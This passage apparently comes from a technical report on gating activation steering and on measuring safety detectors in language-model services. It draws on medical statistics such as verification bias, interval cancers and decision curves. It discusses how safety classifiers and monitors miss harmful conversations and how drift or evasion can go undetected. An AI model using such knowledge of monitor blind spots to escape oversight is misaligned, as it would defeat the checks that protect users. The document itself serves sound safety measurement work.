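Tripathi and colleagues looked for signs in the model's internal activity that steering would backfire in their conversations about patient records. They recorded the activity of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, while the model processed messages pressing it to change a correct answer. They then compared this activity with patterns from related behaviours, such as overclaiming and speculation. A linear classifier using these comparisons separated the conversations that steering harmed from those it rescued with an AUROC of 0.72 for Gemma 3 and 0.71 for MedGemma.

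The activations therefore seem to contain some information about benefit, though the researchers stress that they found an association, not a cause. MedGemma had only 12 harmed conversations, so its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.88.

An AUROC this size would not be enough to improve their gate. Suppose the classifier for Gemma 3 correctly identified 71 per cent of the harms and 71 per cent of the rescues. Turning off steering wherever it predicted harm would prevent 34 of the 48 harms but lose about 140 of the 487 rescues. The classifier also used all four pressure messages, so its prediction would come too late to affect the first replies.

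### Random gates and the VERS experiment

A random gate that fires equally often is the right control because its flags have no covariance with benefit. Its average gain is $E[D] \cdot E[B]$, and any gain the real gate adds beyond that comes from which cases the detector flags.

In the invented example from earlier sections, with a base rate of 2 per cent, steering every output would leave 18,600 more bad outputs per 100,000 than no steering. The gate steers 4.74 per cent of outputs, so a random gate with the same rate would add 882 bad outputs. The real gate removes 312, which makes the detector's choices worth 1,194 outputs. A developer who compared the gate only with constant steering would see an improvement of 18,912, about 94 per cent of which a random gate would also achieve. (These figures assume that steering has the same repair and break rates on flagged and unflagged outputs.)

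If a gate decides once per prompt, a developer who has run every test prompt with and without steering can calculate the random gate's average result from those runs. The developer has to run the random gate when decisions are made repeatedly, because each decision changes the text that follows.

*VERS*, by Ihor Vitenko, includes such a run. The method makes Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, check its work less often by adding a direction at paragraph breaks in its reasoning. The direction makes the next paragraph less likely to begin with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". This saves tokens, but some checks correct mistakes. To find out how many, Vitenko examined 43,539 episodes of doubt in 1,000 unsteered solutions and forced the model to give an answer before and after each one. Only 1.8 per cent of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41.4 per cent left a right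 answer unchanged, and most of the others left a wrong answer wrong.

The gate is meant to preserve useful checks, which are those that correct the answer. At each paragraph break, a probe reads the activation and predicts whether one comes next, with an AUROC of 0.84 on unseen questions. When the probe's score is in the top 10 per cent, the gate suspends steering at that break and the next three. At this threshold, the probe detects 36.6 per cent of the breaks that precede a useful check, but only about 0.5 per cent of all breaks precede one, so roughly 2 per cent of its detections would be correct.

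The control also suspended steering for four breaks at a time, but started at random points. Vitenko tuned the control on 50 training questions so that both methods left about 28 per cent of breaks unsteered, then tested both on 400 hard mathematics questions with four attempts at each.

| | Random skipping | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.75% | 86.75% |
| Tokens saved compared with no steering | 29.5% | 20.1% |
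| Checks that corrected a wrong answer, per solution | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Checks that left a right answer unchanged, per solution | 2.91 | 7.60 |

The gate saved about a third fewer tokens than random skipping. Its accuracy was 1 point lower, which could be chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.6. The gate kept twice as many useful checks but 2.6 times as many unnecessary ones, because suspending steering once could let a whole run of doubt continue.

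With constant steering, the model made only 0.115 useful checks per solution. The gate quadrupled this number, but random skipping alone doubled it, so a comparison without that control would have overstated the gate's benefit.

Vitenko also tried to make the steering direction itself more selective by building it only from unnecessary doubt. The new direction was almost identical to one built from useful doubt, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, and it reduced accuracy about as much as the original direction did.

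The probe's training labels may be part of the problem. They show whether a check corrected the answer in an unsteered solution, but not whether steering at that point would have changed the final answer.

### Gating on predicted benefit

A gate could instead predict the benefit of steering each input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reply to input $x$ would be bad without steering. Let $r_p(x)$ be the chance that steering would repair that reply if it were bad, and $ρ(x)$ the chance that steering would break it if it were good. The expected benefit is

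$$E[B \mid x] = p(x)\,r_p(x) - (1 - p(x))\,ρ(x)$$

If repairs and breaks matter equally, the gate should steer whenever the expected repairs exceed the expected breaks. An ordinary gate estimates only $p(x)$, the probability that the request is harmful, and treats the repair and break rates as the same for every input, so it can rank cases in the wrong order. As an invented example, suppose one reply has a 60 per cent chance of being bad, a repair rate of 10 per cent and a break rate of 20 per cent. Another has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, a repair rate of 90 per cent and a break rate of 10 per cent. An ordinary gate would steer the first reply before the second, although steering would on average make the first worse (−0.02) and the second better (+0.10).

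*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the kind of cascade that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues used for high-stakes conversations, in which a larger model checks the cases the probe is least certain about. The probe's uncertainty does not show whether the larger model would do better. In one case, the probe correctly rated an MRI report as low-stakes, but the uncertainty rule sent it to the larger model, which got it wrong. In another, the probe was confidently wrong about a user who asked how to damage someone's car, so the rule did not send the conversation to the larger model.

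Their method has four steps:

1. They run both classifiers on labelled conversations. For each one, they take the probability that the larger model gives to the correct label and subtract the probability that the probe gives to it. The difference is the delegation value, which is positive when the larger model does better.
2. In use, nobody knows the correct label, so they train a second probe to predict the delegation value from the same activations.
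3. On part of a separate calibration set, they estimate how accurate the cascade would be at each of 100 thresholds and how many conversations it would send on. They drop every threshold for which another does at least as well on both counts and better on one.
4. They test the remaining thresholds on the rest of the calibration set, from the strictest to the most permissive. Each test checks whether the share of conversations sent on stays within a set limit, and they stop at the first failure. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the best estimated accuracy.

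This guarantees, with at least 90 per cent probability, that the chosen threshold keeps to the limit on average. The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy while sending on as few conversations as possible. Both guarantees require new conversations to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so they would not carry over from these balanced test sets to ordinary traffic.

When the limit was 35 per cent and the larger model was Gemma 3 27B, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. Pona and colleagues also tried a weak second model that, on average, did worse than the probe in all four test collections. The method's advantage over the uncertainty rule then grew to 6.6 points, and the method sent on only about 35 per cent of conversations even when the limit was 80 per cent. The weak model did better than the probe on the conversations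 that the method sent.

They also checked the accuracy guarantee by dividing the data at random 500 times and requiring at least 80 per cent accuracy. The method missed this target in 5.6 per cent of the trials, within the 10 per cent it allows. Choosing a threshold by observed accuracy alone missed it in 43.6 per cent. A drawback of the guarantee is that no threshold passed the test in about a third of the trials. When one did pass, the cascade sent on 45 per cent of conversations on average, compared with 21 per cent for the simpler method.

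Pona and colleagues send cases to a stronger classifier and never change a reply, so a steering gate based on the same idea would need its own test. A developer would run each training prompt with and without steering, score both replies and train a probe to predict the difference. Predicting this difference could be difficult, since the delegation-value probe's predictions had a rank correlation with the true values of only 0.33 for the strong model and 0.57 for the weak one. Useful training examples would also be rare. In the invented example with a 2 per cent base rate, steering repairs one output in a hundred, so 1,000 ordinary prompts would provide only about ten repairs. The developer would then have to compare the new gate with an ordinary gate and a random one, with all three firing equally often.

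Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, come closest to such a test. They steered three small models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or including a warning, at many strengths. A language model labelled each of 1.4 million replies as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer answering the prompt coherently). The researchers left out cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept, so every success required steering.

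They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations with and without steering during the first six tokens of the reply. On new concepts, its F1 score averaged about 0.7 across the three outcomes. It correctly classified 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered replies but misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successes as under-steered.

Fan and colleagues used these predictions to choose how strongly to steer. Trying up to 20 strengths in order of predicted success worked about 98 per cent as often as trying all of them, and generated about 11 per cent as many tokens. To use such a classifier as a gate, a developer would have to steer the first few tokens and discard them if the classifier predicted that steering would fail. The gate would also need to predict when steering would spoil a reply that already had the wanted quality, but the researchers excluded those cases from their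 data.

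## Missed cases and outcomes that nobody checks

To tell whether a gate helps, a developer needs to know how many bad outputs the detector misses and how the flagged outputs would have turned out without steering. Both are hard to observe in a running service. Reviewers mostly read flagged cases, so they rarely see a miss, and once the gate has steered a reply, nobody sees the unsteered version.

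### Verification bias

Suppose 100,000 conversations include 1,000 targets, such as requests for help with a crime. The detector flags 700 of the targets and 990 other conversations. Reviewers read every flagged conversation but only a random 1 per cent of the rest, where they find 3 targets that the detector missed.

| Invented example | Targets | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all reviewed | 700 | 990 |
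| Not flagged, reviewed | 3 | 980 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | 297 | 97,030 |

The developer cannot see how the bottom row divides between targets and non-targets. Among the reviewed conversations, the detector caught 700 of 703 targets, which suggests a sensitivity of 99.6 per cent, but the true figure is 70 per cent. The false-alarm rate looks worse than it is, because the detector flagged 990 of the 1,970 reviewed non-targets, or 50 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

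Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who test positive. In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a simple correction, which takes the share of checked cases that have the condition, separately for each test result, and applies it to all cases with that result. Let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the shares of targets that reviewers found in each group. Then

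$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{N_1 p_1}{N_1 p_1 + N_0 p_0}$$

In the invented example, $N_0 p_0$ is 98,310 × 3/983, or about 300, so each of the three misses that the reviewers found represents about 100 misses. The corrected sensitivity is 700/1,000, or 70 per cent.

The correction assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. Suppose the reviewers had instead read 983 unflagged conversations that users had complained about, and found 30 targets. The formula would overestimate the misses, giving 3,000 and a sensitivity of 19 per cent, because people complain more often when something has gone wrong. The developer should count such conversations separately, at a weight of one, and draw a random sample from the other unflagged conversations.

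Statisticians can extend the method to allow for recorded facts, such as a patient's age or the language of a conversation. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that nobody can tell from the data whether an unrecorded fact also influenced the choice of whom to check. A developer can avoid this problem by picking unflagged conversations at random, and the only drawbacks are the time reviewers spend reading them and some loss of privacy for users. Doctors seldom have this option. For example, they cannot biopsy a patient whose scan shows no suspicious spot, because they would not know where to take the sample.

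### Prostate cancer before and after correction

Doctors screen for prostate cancer with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and confirm the disease with a biopsy. In 2003, Punglia and colleagues analysed data on 6,691 men, of whom only 705 had had a biopsy. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) reports that they corrected for the missing biopsies by using the biopsied men to model how the chance of cancer depended on PSA, age, race, family history and a physical examination, and then estimating how many of the other men had cancer. They concluded that the test, at the usual threshold of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, would miss 82 per cent of cancers in men under 60 and 65 per cent in older men.

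For the younger men, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86. The AUROC can rise while sensitivity falls, because the correction also lowers the false-alarm rate. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, noticed that this estimate seemed to depend on doctors having found no cancers among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9. They estimated that this group had about 2,300 men, few of whom would have had a biopsy. If doctors had found a single cancer in this group, the AUROC would have been about 0.78.

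A later trial provides a rough check, because its doctors recommended a biopsy to every man at the end of seven years, whatever his PSA. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues report in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* that sensitivity was 20.5 per cent at the 4.1 threshold, which supports the finding that the test misses most cancers. But the AUROC was only 0.678, or 0.699 for men under 70, which is much closer to the uncorrected figure than to the corrected one. The check is rough because all the men had a low PSA at the start, which probably reduced the AUROC, and because about a third of those eligible for the analysis never had a biopsy.

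A high miss rate does not by itself justify a lower threshold. Only about a fifth of the graded cancers in the trial were of the more aggressive kinds, so many of the missed cancers may have been harmless. Critics of the 2003 study warned for the same reason that more biopsies would lead to more overdiagnosis.

### How many unflagged cases to review

The corrected sensitivity of 70 per cent in the invented example depends on just three conversations. If the reviewers repeated their audit with new random samples of the same size, the number of misses they found would vary by chance.

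| Invented example: misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 88% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 4 | 17% | 64% |
| 5 | 10% | 58% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 54% or less |

A developer who finds three misses can be 95 per cent confident only that audits of this size would find between 0.6 and 8.8 on average. This range corresponds to between 62 and 877 misses in total, and a sensitivity between 44 and 92 per cent. The sensitivity estimates also average 72 per cent, which is slightly too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which uses the same kind of estimate for document searches, attributes this bias to the estimate being a ratio.

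An audit that finds no misses is only weak evidence that the detector rarely misses. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, zero events in $n$ random cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about $3/n$. For 983 conversations, that allows about 300 misses among all the unflagged ones, so the audit could find no misses even if the detector's sensitivity were 70 per cent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests of language models, where 2,000 runs typically produce no failures but do not reveal how rare failures are.

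The precision of the estimate depends mainly on $k$, the number of misses that reviewers find. If $s$ is the detector's sensitivity, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} ≈ \frac{s(1-s)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

To estimate the invented detector's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, reviewers would need to find about 17 misses, which would mean reading about 5,600 unflagged conversations. To get within 5 points, they would need 68 misses and about 22,000 conversations. If targets were ten times rarer, they would have to read ten times as many conversations.

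Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10 per cent, mostly those with high test scores. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by the usual method, contained the true value only 77 per cent of the time. Checking everyone in a study of just 100 people would have given about the same precision.

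Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations in the invented example contain 240 of the 300 misses, and the other 93,310 contain 60. The best split of 983 reviews is about 300 from the high-scoring group and 683 from the rest. Each miss found in the high-scoring group represents about 17 misses, and each one found in the rest represents about 137. On average, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample two and a half times as large.

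Most of the reviews still go to low-scoring conversations. If reviewers skipped these, they would never find the 60 misses there, which might include the detector's worst blind spots. Even 683 reviews have a 64 per cent chance of finding none of them. A second classifier that reads the text could help group the conversations, because it might give high scores to some targets that the probe scored very low.

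Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million online comments, of which 5.9 per cent were toxic. They built a simple keyword filter, which classified about 95 per cent of comments correctly but removed only 33 per cent of the toxic ones. They then measured how many labels were needed to estimate the toxic share of the comments it let through. A separate classifier sorted these comments into groups by score. The researchers labelled a few comments in each group to see how much the labels varied, then labelled more in the groups with the most variation. The best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which comments are toxic.

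### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that reviewers are always right, but doctors, moderators and language models all make errors. When targets are rare, a few harmless cases wrongly labelled as targets can outnumber the real misses. If the reviewers in the invented example mislabelled 0.3 per cent of harmless conversations in this way, they would report about six misses instead of three, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 70 to 54 per cent. A second reviewer should therefore recheck every supposed miss, which takes little time because there are few of them.

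A language model can read far more conversations than people can, but its raw counts need correcting. Earlier, the share of traffic that a detector flags was $q = πs + (1-π)φ$. Solving this for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$π = \frac{q - φ}{s - φ}$$

For a judge, $q$ is the share of cases it labels bad, $s$ is its sensitivity, and $φ$ is its false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the formula for a language model's failure rate.

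Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent reads all 98,310 unflagged conversations in the invented example. It labels about 1,250 as targets, of which 270 are correct. Counting all 1,250 as misses would put the detector's sensitivity at 36 per cent. The formula recovers the correct total of 300 misses and a detector sensitivity of 70 per cent, but only if the developer knows the judge's error rates very precisely. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 1.2 per cent, they would calculate 79 misses and a detector sensitivity of 90 per cent.

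In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to language-model judges and derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. These rates come from a calibration set of cases that people have also labelled. When the judge has evaluated a very large number of cases, only the size of the calibration set matters to the interval's width. In one of their examples, where the judge accepts 30 per cent of answers, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

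Estimating the miss rate takes far more labels when the target is rare. With 1,000 harmless conversations to measure the judge's false-alarm rate, the standard error of the miss rate in the invented example would be about 0.35 percentage points, which is larger than the miss rate itself (0.31 per cent). Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest dividing the labels unequally between the two kinds of case, and in this example nearly all of them should go to harmless conversations.

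The formula also requires the judge to have the same error rates in use as in the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested calibrating a judge on one model's answers and then using it to compare two models. It measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When both models shared a calibration, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

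A developer who uses one judge to compare steered and unsteered replies could make the same mistake. Steering can change a reply's style as well as its content, and the judge might count a stock apology as a proper refusal. The developer should therefore calibrate the judge on both kinds of reply, and also on cases that the detector missed, which may be hard for the judge too. If the judge in the invented example caught only 60 per cent of those missed cases, the formula would give the detector a sensitivity of 78 per cent instead of 70.

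Checking flagged cases with people and the rest with a language model causes a further problem, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. In a study of a simple test for broken elbows, patients who tested positive had an X-ray, while most of those who tested negative got a phone call a week or so later. The test seemed reliable at ruling out fractures. When de Groot and colleagues counted only the patients who had X-rays, including 181 who had tested negative, its reliability fell below the study's target. They recommend reporting results separately for each method of checking.

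### An audit of 20,000 conversations

A developer can use the judge to find likely misses and have people check them, instead of correcting the judge's counts. In the invented example, people would read 1,250 conversations and find 270 misses, instead of reading 983 and finding 3. They would not see the 30 misses that the judge failed to flag, but the estimated sensitivity would still be close to the truth, at 72 per cent.

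In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used this design to study Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by a company that employs several of them. A safety classifier checks users' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows a banner with crisis resources when it finds them. A language model judged 20,000 real conversations four times each, and psychologists reviewed those that it flagged but the classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had already offered crisis resources, so only three users received none.

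To check the judge, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. They found six with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, all of which the judge had flagged. With only six cases, its sensitivity could still be from 54 to 100 per cent. All six users had received crisis resources, so the sample contained no failures, but by the rule of three, up to 0.5 per cent of all conversations could still be failures. That would be 100 of the 20,000 conversations, compared with the three failures that the judge helped to find.

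The study doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, because nobody reviewed the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged. If all 456 were real cases and the judge missed none, the classifier caught 85 per cent of the real cases. But a rate of six cases in 600 suggests only about 200 in the whole set. The classifier missed at least 80, so its sensitivity would then be 60 per cent or less. Six cases are too few to decide between these figures.

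Some cases are hard for any classifier to detect. One user had set up a private code with the chatbot, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot decoded them and offered help.

### Interval cancers

Doctors can also wait to see which people with a negative result become ill. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one that a woman is diagnosed with between two screenings, or within two years of her last one, after screening failed to detect it. Counting these cancers gives an estimate of sensitivity without extra tests on healthy women:

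$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

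| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the range is wide even in a trial this large.

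The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from finding 76 more cancers rather than from having 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnoses, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that women benefited.

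Follow-up also overlooks missed cancers that have not yet caused symptoms. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* estimates how many such cancers remain after a negative PSA test. At a threshold of 4 nanograms per millilitre, including these cancers lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 86.3 to 55.4 per cent.

For a language model, follow-up could include complaints, corrections later in the conversation and reports of harm. Follow-up works best for errors users notice, such as code that doesn't run. A user who gets help with a crime is unlikely to complain, and someone who believes a false medical claim may never discover the mistake. A low complaint rate is therefore poor evidence that a safety detector has few misses.

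### What the reply would have been without steering

Even if reviewers read every conversation, they would see only the steered version of each flagged reply. In the original invented example, the gate flags 4,740 of 100,000 outputs, and 1,800 of these would have been bad without steering. Steering repairs 900 of the bad replies but breaks 588 good ones, which leaves 1,488 bad. A developer who judged the detector by these final replies would estimate its PPV at 31 per cent instead of 38. If the steering repaired every bad reply and broke none, every flag would look like a false alarm, and the developer might switch off a gate that was working.

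The most direct solution is to rerun the same input without steering, and not show the user the second reply. Comparing the two replies to each flagged input gives the PPV, the repair rate and the break rate. Doing the same for a random sample of unflagged inputs shows which gates leave bad replies uncorrected. A hard gate doesn't steer unflagged inputs, so the reply the user saw can be checked without a rerun.

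When the model picks tokens at random, one rerun cannot show what would have happened in a particular case. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply 5 per cent of the time, ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of producing no harmful replies. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers failures as rare as one in a million replies to a given prompt, which ten runs would almost never reveal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that such rare outputs would still occur in a service with enough users.

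Running each prompt once with the intervention and once without it can still measure the net effect across many prompts, but the repair and break rates will include changes that happen by chance, as they did in Liu's exam tests.

Reruns also cannot go past the model's next reply, because the user's next message depends on what the model wrote, and a real user cannot go through the conversation again. An agent that has sent an email or made a payment cannot repeat that step without a simulated copy of its environment.

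A developer can measure these later effects by randomly withholding steering from some flagged cases. Because chance decides who gets steering, any systematic difference in later complaints, follow-up questions or outcomes comes from the steering. This gives the average net effect on flagged cases, but it doesn't show how many replies steering repaired and how many it broke, since each user receives only one reply, either steered or unsteered.

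Random withholding takes more data than reruns. In the invented example, 38 per cent of flagged replies are bad without steering and 31 per cent are bad with it. A developer who withheld steering from 10 per cent of flagged cases would need about 4,700 flagged cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Withholding steering would also lead to about 31 more bad replies. About 560 paired reruns would be enough if the model always picked its most probable token.

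The gate's purpose determines whether those 31 replies are acceptable. Withholding a gate that discourages flattery or needless doubt does little harm if nobody yet knows whether it helps. But it would be wrong to measure a gate's effect by withholding it if it prevents instructions for weapons or helps people who may be suicidal. De Groot and colleagues describe the same limit in medicine. Following patients with suspected appendicitis without operating would show who recovers unaided, but withholding surgery from all of them would be unethical. For dangerous requests, the developer can instead rerun inputs in a closed system or test the gate on invented ones.

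A hard threshold allows another comparison that doesn't withhold steering from any conversation that would normally get it. Conversations just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but the gate steers only those above, so a sudden change in reply quality at the threshold estimates the effect of steering on borderline cases. It doesn't measure the effect on conversations with much higher scores, where steering may work better or worse.

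Before launch, a developer can run the detector and log its scores without steering any replies. Reviewers can then measure error recall, the false-alarm rate and the PPV directly, as long as they also sample unflagged cases, but they can't measure the repair or break rate. The log may make the detector look better than it will be in use, because attackers have no reason to evade a gate that does nothing. Logging is acceptable if the service already runs safely without the gate, or if another safeguard stays on. Keeping a working gate switched off to collect data raises the same objection as random withholding, and it affects every user.

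### Changing traffic

All these measurements describe the traffic at the time they were made, and a developer can't review thousands of conversations every week. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to estimate a safety classifier's errors continuously without new labels. Their classifiers are language models that label each exchange safe or unsafe. One probe uses the classifier's activations to estimate the chance that a "safe" verdict is a miss, and another uses them to estimate the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. The system reverses a verdict if its estimated chance of being wrong is above 50%.

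Across three classifiers and two datasets, this method caught between 29 and 81 per cent of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had missed. It also reduced false alarms in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. Another language model supplied the labels treated as correct, though its judgments agreed well with human ones.

The probes' estimates can also be used to detect changes in traffic. In each of 100 runs, the researchers gradually added harmful content of a kind the probes had not been trained on to one classifier's traffic, until it made up 30 per cent of the total. They tested ten kinds of content. The system raised an alarm in every run, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic. A simpler monitor that tracked only the classifier's scores detected all 100 changes slightly later and raised no false alarms.

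After each alarm, the system requested 300 new labels at a time to retrain the probes. In 79 of the 100 cases, it met its earlier standard within its label budget, typically after 600 labels in total, including those for a final check. Retraining often changed little, as the share of unsafe exchanges caught rose in only 44 of those 79 cases.

The alarm typically came when the new content made up 11.5 per cent of traffic, after about 420 such exchanges. A real attack might never reach that share. The added content was also artificial, and the probes' estimates are reliable only while they still fit current traffic, and that fit may have changed.

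When the researchers added several kinds of content one after another, two of the later additions raised no alarm. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so nobody could tell whether those additions did any harm. A developer would therefore need to review a small random sample of unflagged traffic regularly, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

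## Weighing the benefit of a gate against its harm

If a repair and a break count equally, as they have so far, the invented gate helps at a 2 per cent base rate because its 900 repairs outnumber its 588 breaks. But a developer may accept many breaks for each repair if a repair stops the model from giving instructions for a poison and a break spoils a recipe. If the gate only removes flattery and sometimes ruins working code, a single break may matter more than several repairs. Medical researchers have developed two tools for weighing such gains against losses, the treatment threshold and net benefit.

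### The treatment threshold

In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor who has no more tests to run should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their argument. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, $b$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $h$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if $pb$ exceeds $(1-p)h$, which happens when $p$ is above

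$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + b/h}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting cases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start toxic chemotherapy.

Steering sometimes fails, so the formula needs the repair and break rates. Let $B$ be the value of turning a bad reply into a good one and $C$ the cost of doing the reverse. On average, steering a bad reply gains $r_p B$ and steering a good one loses $ρC$. A gate should therefore steer when the odds that the reply would be bad satisfy

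$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{ρ\,C}{r_p\,B}$$

If $C$ equals $B$, the right side is 0.4 in the invented example, which corresponds to the earlier break-even PPV of 29 per cent. The gate's PPV is above that threshold at a 2 per cent base rate (38 per cent) and below it at 1 per cent (23 per cent). The threshold falls to 17 per cent if a break matters half as much as a repair, so the gate helps at both base rates, and rises to 44 per cent if a break matters twice as much, so the gate does harm at both.

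Djulbegovic and colleagues also account for how well the treatment works. A patient who has had one blood clot should take a preventive drug if the risk of another clot exceeds the drug's own harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients and prevents 80 per cent of clots. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5 per cent. If the drug prevented only 40 per cent of clots, the risk would have to be above 5 per cent. Similarly, halving a gate's repair rate doubles the odds needed to justify steering.

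They warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. A developer could make a similar mistake by combining the probability that a reply will be bad with the average benefit of steering a harmful request. That average is already lower because the model refuses some harmful requests without steering, so the calculation would subtract those refusals twice.

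### Net benefit

The threshold tells a developer when to steer a single reply. To evaluate a gate on all its traffic, the developer can use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

$$\text{net benefit} = πs - (1-π)\,φ\,w, \qquad w = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

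The first term is the share of people who are true positives. The second is the share who are false positives, multiplied by a weight set by the treatment threshold. A doctor who would treat at a 10 per cent chance of disease accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive.

For the invented gate with $C$ equal to $B$, the weight is 0.4. The 1,800 correct flags and 2,940 false alarms per 100,000 outputs then have a net benefit of 624 correct flags. Steering repairs half of the outputs that the detector correctly flags, so this is worth 312 repairs. Including the repair and break rates in the formula gives the same result directly, in repairs per output:

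$$\text{net benefit} = e_0 r_d r_p - (1-e_0)\,φρ\,\frac{C}{B}$$

Evaluations of medical screening sometimes leave out what happens after detection. In *Assessing the value of screening tools*, Iragorri and Spackman (2018) reviewed 68 cost-effectiveness studies published in 2017 and found that 15 did not include treatment. They recommend modelling treatment and the consequences for people who get false positive or false negative results.

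### Never, always or gated steering

A decision curve compares a test with treating everyone and treating no one, over a range of thresholds. A gate can similarly be compared with steering every output and steering none. In the invented example, with a 2 per cent base rate, steering all 100,000 outputs repairs 1,000 and breaks 19,600.

| Cost of a break ÷ value of a repair | Treatment threshold | Never steer | Always steer | Gate |
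|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0 | **+980** | +899 |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0 | +804 | **+894** |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0 | −960 | **+841** |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0 | −8,800 | **+606** |
| 1 | 29% | 0 | −18,600 | **+312** |
| 1.5 | 38% | 0 | −28,400 | **+18** |
| 2 | 44% | **0** | −38,200 | −276 |

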